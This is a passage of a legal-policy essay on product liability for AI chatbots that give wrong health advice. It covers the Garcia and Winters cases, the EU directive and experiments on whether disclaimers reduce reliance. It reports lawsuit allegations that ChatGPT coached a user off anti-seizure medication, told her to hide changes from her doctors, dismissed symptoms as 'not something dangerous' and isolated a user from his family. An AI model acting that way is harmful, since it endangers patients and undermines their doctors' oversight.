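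A company that sells dosing software to doctors could argue for the same treatment, though courts have not settled how far the rule extends to AI. The argument depends on the doctor being able to use the warning, and a doctor who learns that a program misreads one scan in fifty still doesn't know which ones. The argument fails for the clinic's website, because no doctor read the assistant's answer before the patient took the ibuprofen.

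Direct advertising to patients also weakens the case for the rule. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a company that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women could not rely on warnings to doctors alone. Few other states have adopted this position, but the reasoning applies readily to a chatbot marketed to the public as a source of health advice.

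The seller of the clinic's assistant could still argue that warning patients was the clinic's job. Under *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a California asbestos case, a supplier may leave warnings to a knowledgeable business customer if it actually and reasonably relies on that customer to pass them on. The seller might meet that test if it gave the clinic detailed figures on drug errors. But if it told the clinic that the assistant was as accurate as an expert, it would struggle to show that it relied on the clinic to tell patients otherwise.

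### When a warning is not enough

Under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller that gave a warning could assume that people would read and follow it, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective. Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, however, a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must generally do so instead of issuing a warning that would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The comment explains that warnings don't reach everyone, and that the people they do reach may be inattentive or have too little motivation to comply. If no reasonable redesign is available, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

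The Texas Supreme Court followed this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Goodrich relied on the older rule, but the court upheld the finding of a design defect because there was evidence that competitors already used a safer design. The jury could consider the warning as one factor in deciding whether the tyre was reasonably safe.

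Critics of this approach object that careful customers end up paying for redesigns that only careless ones need. They also worry about hindsight, because after almost any accident a good expert can describe a product that would have prevented it. These objections are more serious for chatbots than for tyres. Stronger wire doesn't make a tyre less useful, but an assistant that refuses all medical questions can't help people who have good reasons to ask and perhaps no doctor to call.

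Yet the Restatement's reasons for preferring redesign also apply strongly to chatbots. Experiments can measure how much a general disclaimer changes behaviour, but even a user who takes the disclaimer seriously may not think to check a confident answer about ibuprofen. If the seller could practically have sent questions about blood thinners to a nurse, the disclaimer should not excuse its failure to do so.

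### Proving that a better warning would have helped

A claimant who alleges failure to warn must prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury, usually because they would have acted differently. This is hard to prove honestly, because few people know what they would have done, and claimants have a reason to say they would have heeded the warning.

Some states, including New Jersey, therefore presume that the person would have heeded an adequate warning. The seller can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the person habitually ignored warnings. Federal courts applying California law have declined to adopt this presumption, which matters because many of the suits against OpenAI are in California.

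The presumption is in tension with comment l, which favours safer designs because people often ignore warnings. The best defence of the presumption is probably that the seller created the uncertainty by leaving out the warning and so should bear the consequences.

The lawyer in the opening example would struggle even with the presumption. Court decisions, bar guidance and the notice on the screen had all warned about invented citations, and one more sentence seems unlikely to have made the difference. The patient has a better case. If the answer had come with a message saying that the assistant misses dangerous combinations and that a pharmacist can check them, the patient might well have called one. It is much harder to show that rewording the general disclaimer would have prompted that call.

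Users who never read the existing notice may also have trouble claiming that it was inadequate. Florida courts, for example, have held that someone who didn't read a label can't blame the injury on information missing from it. Such a user could still argue that the notice was too faint or badly placed to be seen. Design claims mostly avoid this problem, since a filter on drug questions works whether or not the patient reads the notice.

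### Why most financial losses fall outside

Product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, but it covers financial losses that follow from bodily injury or from damage to property other than the product itself. A patient who loses $20,000 in wages because a chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen put them in hospital can therefore recover those wages, while a user who loses $20,000 because of a wrong answer about tax generally can't recover the money under product liability.

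*East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) was a shipping case about turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court left such losses to contract law, reasoning that a business that buys a product can bargain for a guarantee or accept a lower price without one. That reasoning is plausible for a law firm that buys research software, but the firm's client never bargained with the seller. For strangers like the client, courts rely more on the fear of unlimited liability. A chatbot could give a million people the same wrong answer about a pension rule, and nothing would cap their combined losses.

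This excludes most of the harm from wrong legal and financial answers, whatever the quality of the product's warnings or design. People who suffer this harm have to use misrepresentation, contract or consumer-protection law instead.

### What *Garcia* decided

Even someone with a bodily injury must show that the chatbot, or the relevant part of it, counts as a product. The best-known American ruling on that question is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court.

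The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service rather than a product. In May 2025 Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She wrote that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products, and part of Garcia's complaint was about what the characters had said. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and used characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app, as opposed to "ideas or expressions within the app".

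Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, and was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that its output was protected speech. Conway also ruled that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed on the theory that Google had helped build its technology into a defective product. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective. Some summaries overstate the ruling. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025), for example, says the court found that a chatbot is a product under Florida law, that its outputs are not protected speech and that Google's involvement made Google liable.

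ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law-firm briefing, also says that the ruling rejected a defence under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people post. That appears to be a mistake, because the company's core arguments for dismissal, which Rinkerman (2026) lists in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, concern the First Amendment and state law.

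Conway also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed. The company had objected that Garcia did not claim to have monitored her son's use of technology or routinely read warnings. Conway found no legal authority requiring a claimant to plead a history of heeding warnings. Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers was enough.

Accounts also conflict on when the case was settled. According to Rinkerman, the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described an agreement "in principle" covering several families' suits. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, according to *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (Mealey's, 2026), and JURIST adds that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement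 or reopen the case for good cause. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) puts the settlement in 2025, which these January reports contradict.

No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling because Conway had refused in July 2025 to allow an early appeal. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

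In October 2026 Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer under court supervision. People with later claims against it may collect little money, which makes the ruling on Google more important. If a large developer can be liable for its part in a smaller company's product, an injured person doesn't have to depend on the smaller company's finances.

### Whether a wrong answer is a design defect

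Someone hurt by a wrong answer would find it hard to rely on *Garcia*, because an answer is information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim, holding that the information in a book is not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass.

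The seller would compare the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen to the mushroom book, while the patient would reply that the defect was the lack of any safeguard for drug questions. *Garcia*'s distinction is hard to apply here because designing a chatbot consists largely of influencing its answers. The patient's argument is strongest for features that a court can describe without judging whether a particular sentence is true, such as an alert that brings in a nurse. It is weaker if the only complaint is that the model got a fact wrong.

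A claimant who loses this argument may still have a negligence claim. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) cites a California court's ruling that social media platforms were not products, though the court let negligence claims over them proceed. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for negligent design.

### The suits over medical advice

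Several people have since sued OpenAI over medical answers from ChatGPT, and their cases are closer to the patient's situation. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters had used ChatGPT since June 2024 and came to rely on it for health advice after doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for years. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model he used, diagnosed a nervous system disorder, drew up a recovery plan and advised him to stay in his recliner and limit his movement.

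On 13 July 2025 Winters suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which clots block blood vessels in the lungs. His doctors allegedly said that immobility had probably caused it. Hours before the embolism, he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". The complaint describes the tenderness as an early sign of the embolism.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's warnings became rarer as its conversations with Winters grew longer. In October 2024, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. If later conversations included such advice less often, the warnings were rarest when Winters was relying on the product most. That would be partly a design problem, since the software controls when these messages appear.

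Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without a licence. According to ArentFox Schiff, he wants the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically in medical emergencies, refuse requests for diagnosis and treatment, and pause its ChatGPT Health service until independent auditors have examined it. Alternative designs like these differ a good deal in how much useful information users would lose. A complete refusal to discuss diagnosis would deprive many people of useful information, while a rule that urges users with possible signs of a blood clot to seek urgent care would take away very little.

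OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. This is a limited defence because product law covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had acknowledged the risk of emotional overreliance in its safety documentation before Winters was injured.

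Causation may be OpenAI's better argument. Relatives had urged Winters to get medical care, so the company can ask why a printed warning would have persuaded him when they could not. Winters replies that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and convinced him that seeking care was unnecessary and possibly fatal. That reply supports the design claim more than the failure-to-warn claim.

Winters will also need evidence about what safer design was possible in 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a model with 71 per cent fewer factual problems in health answers, according to a briefing by ArentFox Schiff. California lets jurors in strict-liability cases hear about such later improvements, though the company can respond that they weren't yet available. The briefing also cites a Mount Sinai study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of genuine emergencies. That result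 could mean that OpenAI neglected a serious risk or that the problem was hard to solve, and a jury would need expert help to decide which.

The court has joined *Winters* to a group of related cases called the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". This coordination is an administrative step that puts similar cases before one judge. It doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product, so McWaters and Stubblefield read too much into it when they take it as a sign that courts are willing to accept product claims against AI companies. The allegations in *Winters* remain unproved.

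The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, filed a similar suit in California on 27 October 2026. Wan had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the alleged reduction was from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none, and that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

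By 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, Dupré (2026) reported in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*. She asked ChatGPT whether they could cut her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT allegedly replied that she could and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT advised her to hide medication changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

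If those allegations are true, the learned intermediary rule doesn't help OpenAI much. Wan had a doctor who could have explained the danger of stopping the drug, but a doctor can't reduce a risk the patient is hiding. OpenAI could argue that someone who had lived with epilepsy since youth already knew stopping her medicine was dangerous. Her parents could answer that ChatGPT had persuaded her that a gradual reduction was safe, which would make a general warning about AI errors look especially inadequate.

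Other families and users have sued over drug advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers the death of Samuel Nelson, a student to whom ChatGPT allegedly recommended a mixture of Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, David Rosenthal alleges in a separate case that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and dosages before he was hospitalised with mental health problems.

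A suit over a shooting at Florida State University describes misplaced reliance itself as a hazard. According to Rinkerman's summary, the complaint lists false outputs that appear authoritative and a style of presentation that foreseeably leads people to rely on them. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be less useful against the patient, because it is much easier for a company to foresee that people will follow medical advice than to foresee a particular crime.

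### The European directive

The European Union has legislated on part of what American judges are still deciding. Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. An AI developer therefore counts as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

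A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Courts must consider how the seller presented the product, including its labels and instructions, along with the product's foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. An advertisement promising expert medical answers would therefore strengthen the patient's case. A warning may lower the level of safety people are entitled to expect, but according to the directive's preamble it cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This is close to the American position in comment l.

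The directive does not fully settle the question raised by the mushroom book, because its preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. In *VI v. Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, since the advice was not part of its physical characteristics. A chatbot seller could argue that a wrong answer is also only information. The patient could reply that the software's function is to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The patient's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

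The directive helps the patient in two more ways. A company remains responsible for defects that arise while it still controls the product, for example through software updates, whereas the Restatement's test is whether the product was defective when sold. A company also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. The directive does not help the lawyer's client, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data but not purely financial loss.

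Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, and national law governs the size of the reduction. But the clinic's failure to supervise its assistant would not reduce what the patient could recover from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would have to seek a contribution from the clinic.

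## What general disclaimers do to reliance

The Restatement prefers safer designs partly because people often fail to notice or follow warnings. Researchers have now run several experiments on how often general disclaimers on AI products fail in this way. The results matter a good deal to the marketer in the opening example, whose only visible precaution was a line of grey print.

### Fewer wrong answers without losing the right ones

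A disclaimer that scared people away from an assistant would prevent every error, but they would also lose its correct answers. A disclaimer counts as prevention only if it reduces the number of wrong answers people follow without making them reject as many right ones. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and relying on one's own judgement when it is wrong.

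Suppose a user disagrees with an assistant on 100 questions, and the assistant is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The table shows how the user might behave without a disclaimer and with each of two hypothetical ones.

| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 60 (75%) | 15 (75%) | 1.0 |
| Disclaimer that lowers trust in every answer | 40 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 1.0 |
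| Disclaimer that helps the user tell answers apart | 60 (75%) | 10 (50%) | 1.5 |

The last column uses a measure from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which divides the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often, as if they could not tell helpful advice from harmful advice.

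The disclaimer that lowers trust in every answer prevents five errors but also makes the user ignore twenty right answers. It could still be worth having if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as ignoring a right one, which is plausible for questions about blood thinners but not for film recommendations. Users can also avoid the trade-off by checking doubtful answers instead of rejecting them, since they then keep the right ones and lose only time.

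### ChatGPT's own notice

For years ChatGPT has carried the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a test of this notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback. Students who saw it changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 15.3 per cent for those who did not.

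Kiyak and colleagues explain this as a floor effect. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully, the students gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. They relied on ChatGPT so little that the notice could hardly lower their reliance further. The explanation is plausible for people with four years of medical training and an answer of their own. It also means the trial is weak evidence about patients who start out believing the assistant.

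The estimate is also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. From a baseline of 15.3 per cent, that gives a rate of about 8 to 32 per cent with the notice, so the notice could have halved the changes of mind or doubled them. The word "fail" in the paper's title is stronger than this result supports. The cases were also designed to be ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not following a wrong answer. The trial measured how readily students take advice, which is only part of what a court would want to know.

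One result weakly suggests that the notice made students think. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60 per cent of students given the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51 per cent of the others. If the notice had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same notice against a misleading text. In their first experiment, with 603 American adults, most participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The researchers had generated the article with ChatGPT and edited it. Participants who read it agreed more with claims supporting the theory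 than a control group did. Adding ChatGPT's notice after the article did not significantly change their trust in AI or the article's influence on them. The researchers calculated that the data on influence were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. This is stronger evidence of no effect than the study of medical students provides.

Another group first read a 174-word passage on why AI systems can be biased or invent things. The passage lowered their general trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as before. A second experiment with 620 people and a longer passage had a similar result. A 77-word correction that stated the article's evidence was largely incorrect and described the main criticisms of the theory worked better. Only the passage and correction together brought readers' views back to about the level of people who had never seen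 the misleading claims.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers didn't know enough about economics to spot the flaws. A patient who takes the grey disclaimer seriously may be in the same position, knowing that the assistant can be wrong but not knowing enough about warfarin to see that it is wrong about ibuprofen. The correction that worked is of limited use to a marketer, because a company that knew which answer was wrong would fix it. The participants were also giving opinions on a political question, which is quite different from deciding whether to take a pill.

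Similarly, warnings about other misleading media seldom eliminate the effect of misinformation and sometimes make people sceptical in general, according to *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*.

### Disclaimers inside the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson got a better result with a disclaimer in the text of the advice. They recruited 400 online workers, who each answered two difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans two jars contained. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong on about half of the logic questions. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might lack context.

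On the logic questions, participants followed bad advice 56 per cent of the time without the disclaimer and 44 per cent with it. They followed good advice 66 per cent of the time without it and 71 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratio of the rate for good advice to the rate for bad advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62. A disclaimer ought to produce this kind of improvement, but the share of correct final answers did not change significantly.

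The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The disclaimer group followed bad advice 53 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without it, and good advice 74 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent. Neither difference was significant, but the pattern looks more like a general loss of trust than better judgement.

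The difference may arise because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to find the flaw in a bad argument, while someone guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar can't see the ones in the middle. If so, a disclaimer helps most when a suspicious user can judge the answer from what is on the screen. It would probably help less with the ibuprofen question, which a user can't easily check that way.

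The improvement on the logic questions may also be due to chance. The researchers compared three kinds of intervention with the control group on 12 measures each, and the plan they registered in advance did not adjust for the number of comparisons. About two of the 36 comparisons would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance even if no intervention worked. Participants also had to commit to an answer first, which encourages thinking, and the patient who asked about ibuprofen probably had not done that. However, the researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the experiment could not detect the main benefit a disclaimer is supposed to have, which is getting people to check.

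A classroom experiment came closer to ordinary use. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied 199 students on a database course at a Canadian university, whose marks on the assignment counted as a bonus towards their grade. The students answered a question alone and then revised their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. The researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply to a randomly chosen group with a reminder of its limitations and the need to check.

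The tutor handled this question badly, and the average mark fell after students used it. It fell by 0.05 out of 1 for students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 for the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The students with reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, an average of 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they were supplying more of their own reasoning. Because the tutor was mostly misleading, the experiment can't show whether the reminders would have lowered students' marks on a question it answered well.

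The students' comments are relevant to who should check for mistakes. Many trusted the tutor because the instructor had approved it, and one wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes. None mentioned the reminders. A clinic that puts an assistant on its own website gives patients a similar reason to trust it, which works against any warning about possible mistakes.

### Scepticism and checking

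A general disclaimer is in effect an instruction to be sceptical, and Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested such an instruction in *Interacting with fallible AI*. In four experiments, 131 people sorted images with advice from a supposed AI that became much less accurate partway through. Some were told at the start to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice.

The people given this instruction accepted 44.2 per cent of the wrong advice and 85.1 per cent of the right advice, compared with 46.0 and 85.9 per cent for the others. About four-fifths of the advice was right, so for every thousand pieces of advice they accepted roughly four fewer wrong answers and six fewer right ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In an analysis that allowed for how well each person did without advice, the sceptical group gained less from correct advice and was at most slightly less harmed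 by wrong advice.

Peters and Scharlau themselves draw the parallel with chatbot disclaimers. They also note that their instruction appeared only once, while the classroom tutor repeated its reminder in every reply. Participants had little at stake, and most had no expertise in judging the images, so professionals might do better.

Even people who check a chatbot's answer may not use an independent source. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. But those who trusted the chatbot highly tended either not to check or to ask the same chatbot again, as one of the lawyers in *Mata* did. The notice "Check important info" does nothing to prevent this.

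*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) is a survey that showed 115 people 15 chatbot conversations about health problems. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 to 89 per cent for conversations with a disclaimer and from 41 to 89 per cent for those without. The conversations also differed in symptoms and accuracy, so the comparison cannot isolate the disclaimer's effect.

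In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people and found that a disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much they thought it had influenced them. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts without one, barely below the 3.23 to 3.40 for texts with one, so their ratings can't be a good measure of real influence. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more because of it. That idea deserves a larger test.

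### When the notice becomes familiar

People gradually stop responding to something they see repeatedly without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Research on older warnings, such as hospital monitor alarms, describes a related problem called alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. A general disclaimer is prone to both problems because it looks the same every time and appears beside both right and wrong answers.

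If an assistant gets one answer in twenty wrong, a disclaimer shown with every answer accompanies a correct one 95 per cent of the time. If the company cuts the error rate to one in a hundred, that rises to 99 per cent. Users then have more reason to ignore the disclaimer and are probably less prepared for the errors that remain.

None of the experiments lasted long enough to measure whether a disclaimer's effect fades with repeated exposure. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, whereas a heavy user such as Bowen Wan would have seen a standing notice every day. Bo, Wan and Anderson acknowledge that the effect might not last and expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users.

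Habituation may also help explain why the experiments disagree. The medical students and the readers of the economics article saw ChatGPT's actual notice, which many of them must have seen before, and it had no detectable effect on what they did or believed. The two experiments that found some benefit put new wording inside the answer itself. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the tasks and participants also differed. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest varying the wording or showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely, which would make it a targeted warning.

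### Medical disclaimers are disappearing

Disclaimers inside the answer look more promising than a standing notice, but newer models include them less often in medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each model every question three times, all between February and April 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 release year to 0.97 per cent for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

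Disclaimer rates varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3 per cent of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Even in the year when disclaimers were most common, the patient on warfarin would almost never have seen one.

Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, which included disclaimers with 26 to 69 per cent of images, depending on the type. The average across the four models would be about 10 per cent. The figures for written questions don't have this problem.

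A newer study seems to contradict the decline. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 questions from real patients to four models on 5 July 2025 and rated the 908 answers. The models recommended seeing a medical professional in 97 per cent of the answers, and fewer than 1 per cent contained neither a disclaimer nor such a recommendation.

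Most of the gap comes from how the two studies define a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the AI is not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice, and deliberately excluded suggestions to consult a doctor. Reis and colleagues counted both. Models may well have stopped describing their own limits while continuing to send people to doctors. For someone deciding what to do, "see a doctor today" is probably more useful than "I am an AI", because they can act on it.

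All four models gave more urgent recommendations for more urgent symptoms, which a general disclaimer cannot do. But most of the models told the majority of people with minor complaints to see a doctor. Users who get that advice every time may learn to ignore it, just as they ignore a disclaimer. The patients asked about undiagnosed symptoms, so the results provide little evidence of how the models handle drug interactions.

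Neither study covers the models released in 2026. Both tested models outside the apps most people use, so they did not count any notices those apps display. Both also tested only single questions, so they could not detect the decline over long conversations that Scott Winters alleges.

### What a company can prove with its disclaimer

A company that relies on its disclaimer in court will have little evidence from real customers to support it. In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues found that direct studies of how consumers respond to false answers from organisations' AI advisors in real settings "remain rare". None of the 18 studies in their table compares people who use a marketed product with its standing notice to people who use it without the notice. Blanchard and colleagues judged general warnings to have the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed.

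AI companies could fill this gap by showing different notices to randomly chosen users and comparing how often they open a cited source or question an answer. Showing some users no notice might be hard to justify, but testing the current wording against a better one would not be. A company that has never run such a test can prove that it displayed the disclaimer, but it has no good basis for arguing that the disclaimer made users check its answers.

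The best experimental result gives a rough idea of how much protection a court could assume a disclaimer provides. On the logic questions, the disclaimer reduced the rate at which people followed bad advice from 56 to 44 per cent. Taken at face value, it prevented about a fifth of these errors (12 out of 56). If comment l applies to the product, it is hard to deny that the remaining four-fifths is a significant part of the risk. A practical redesign, such as sending questions about blood thinners to a nurse, would only have to prevent a larger share of errors than the disclaimer did.

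The same figure weakens the case of a claimant who blames an injury on the lack of a general disclaimer. If a disclaimer prevents one such error in five, it probably would not have prevented the claimant's, and civil courts usually require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. Companies also weaken their own position if they argue that a disclaimer they displayed was effective but that one they omitted would have made no difference.

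The evidence does not justify treating every disclaimer as worthless. The trial with medical students was too small to rule out a useful effect, and Reis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. A particular user may also have read and understood the notice, as Riehl apparently did in *Walters*. A court can find that a user did so from evidence such as the user's earlier messages or experience with the tool's mistakes, but the notice's presence on the page is poor evidence that the user read or understood it.

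Regulators have more freedom than courts because they can ask for evidence before accepting a disclaimer as a remedy. When Italy's competition authority closed its DeepSeek investigation in return for more prominent warnings, little research suggested that prominence alone would change what users did. An authority could require the company to test the new warning on questions with known answers and report how much it reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and on right ones. This would resemble the FTC's substantiation rule, applied to the company's claim that its warning works.

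## What sales claims, sources and added effort do to reliance

The case against marketers depends on whether people rely more on an AI product when its seller describes it as more capable. The best evidence comes from studies of drivers, in which researchers watched what people did after hearing different descriptions of the same car technology. Studies of chatbots have mostly measured beliefs rather than behavior, or varied something other than an advertised claim.

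### Names and sales pitches in cars

Some driver-assistance systems steer and control speed but still need an attentive driver. For *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, asked 2,005 drivers about five of these systems by telephone. The drivers heard only each system's name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system, compared with at most 33 per cent for any other system. The survey did not measure how people drove.

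IIHS has also surveyed owners of such cars. Users of Cadillac's Super Cruise were the most likely to say that something unsafe with the system off became safe with it on. IIHS wrote in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* that marketing had probably contributed, since commercials showed Super Cruise drivers clapping along to a song. But Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its owners were mostly men, so the survey can't separate the effect of the advertising from the effects of the product or its buyers.

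Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, measured how drivers behaved. They gave each of 90 drivers one of two introductions to the same car, which had Super Cruise. One introduction called the system "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do. The other called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which published the study, neither introduction contained false information or left out important safety information. The drivers then used the system on a highway for about 35 minutes.

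The AutonoDrive group had their hands away from the wheel 88 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the DriveAssist group. Their feet were away from the pedals 70 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent. The system allowed hands-free driving, so these figures indicate confidence rather than misuse. More worryingly, 56 per cent of the AutonoDrive group still wrongly thought after the drive that the system responded to cars beside them, compared with 16 per cent of the DriveAssist group.

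When the system suddenly handed back control, 23 per cent of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6 per cent of the others. But the researchers had chosen four seconds as their threshold, and on that measure the difference could easily be due to chance. All but two of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road constantly. The more enthusiastic introduction still raised confidence, which suggests that a true statement about the user's duties does not cancel the effect of a sales pitch.

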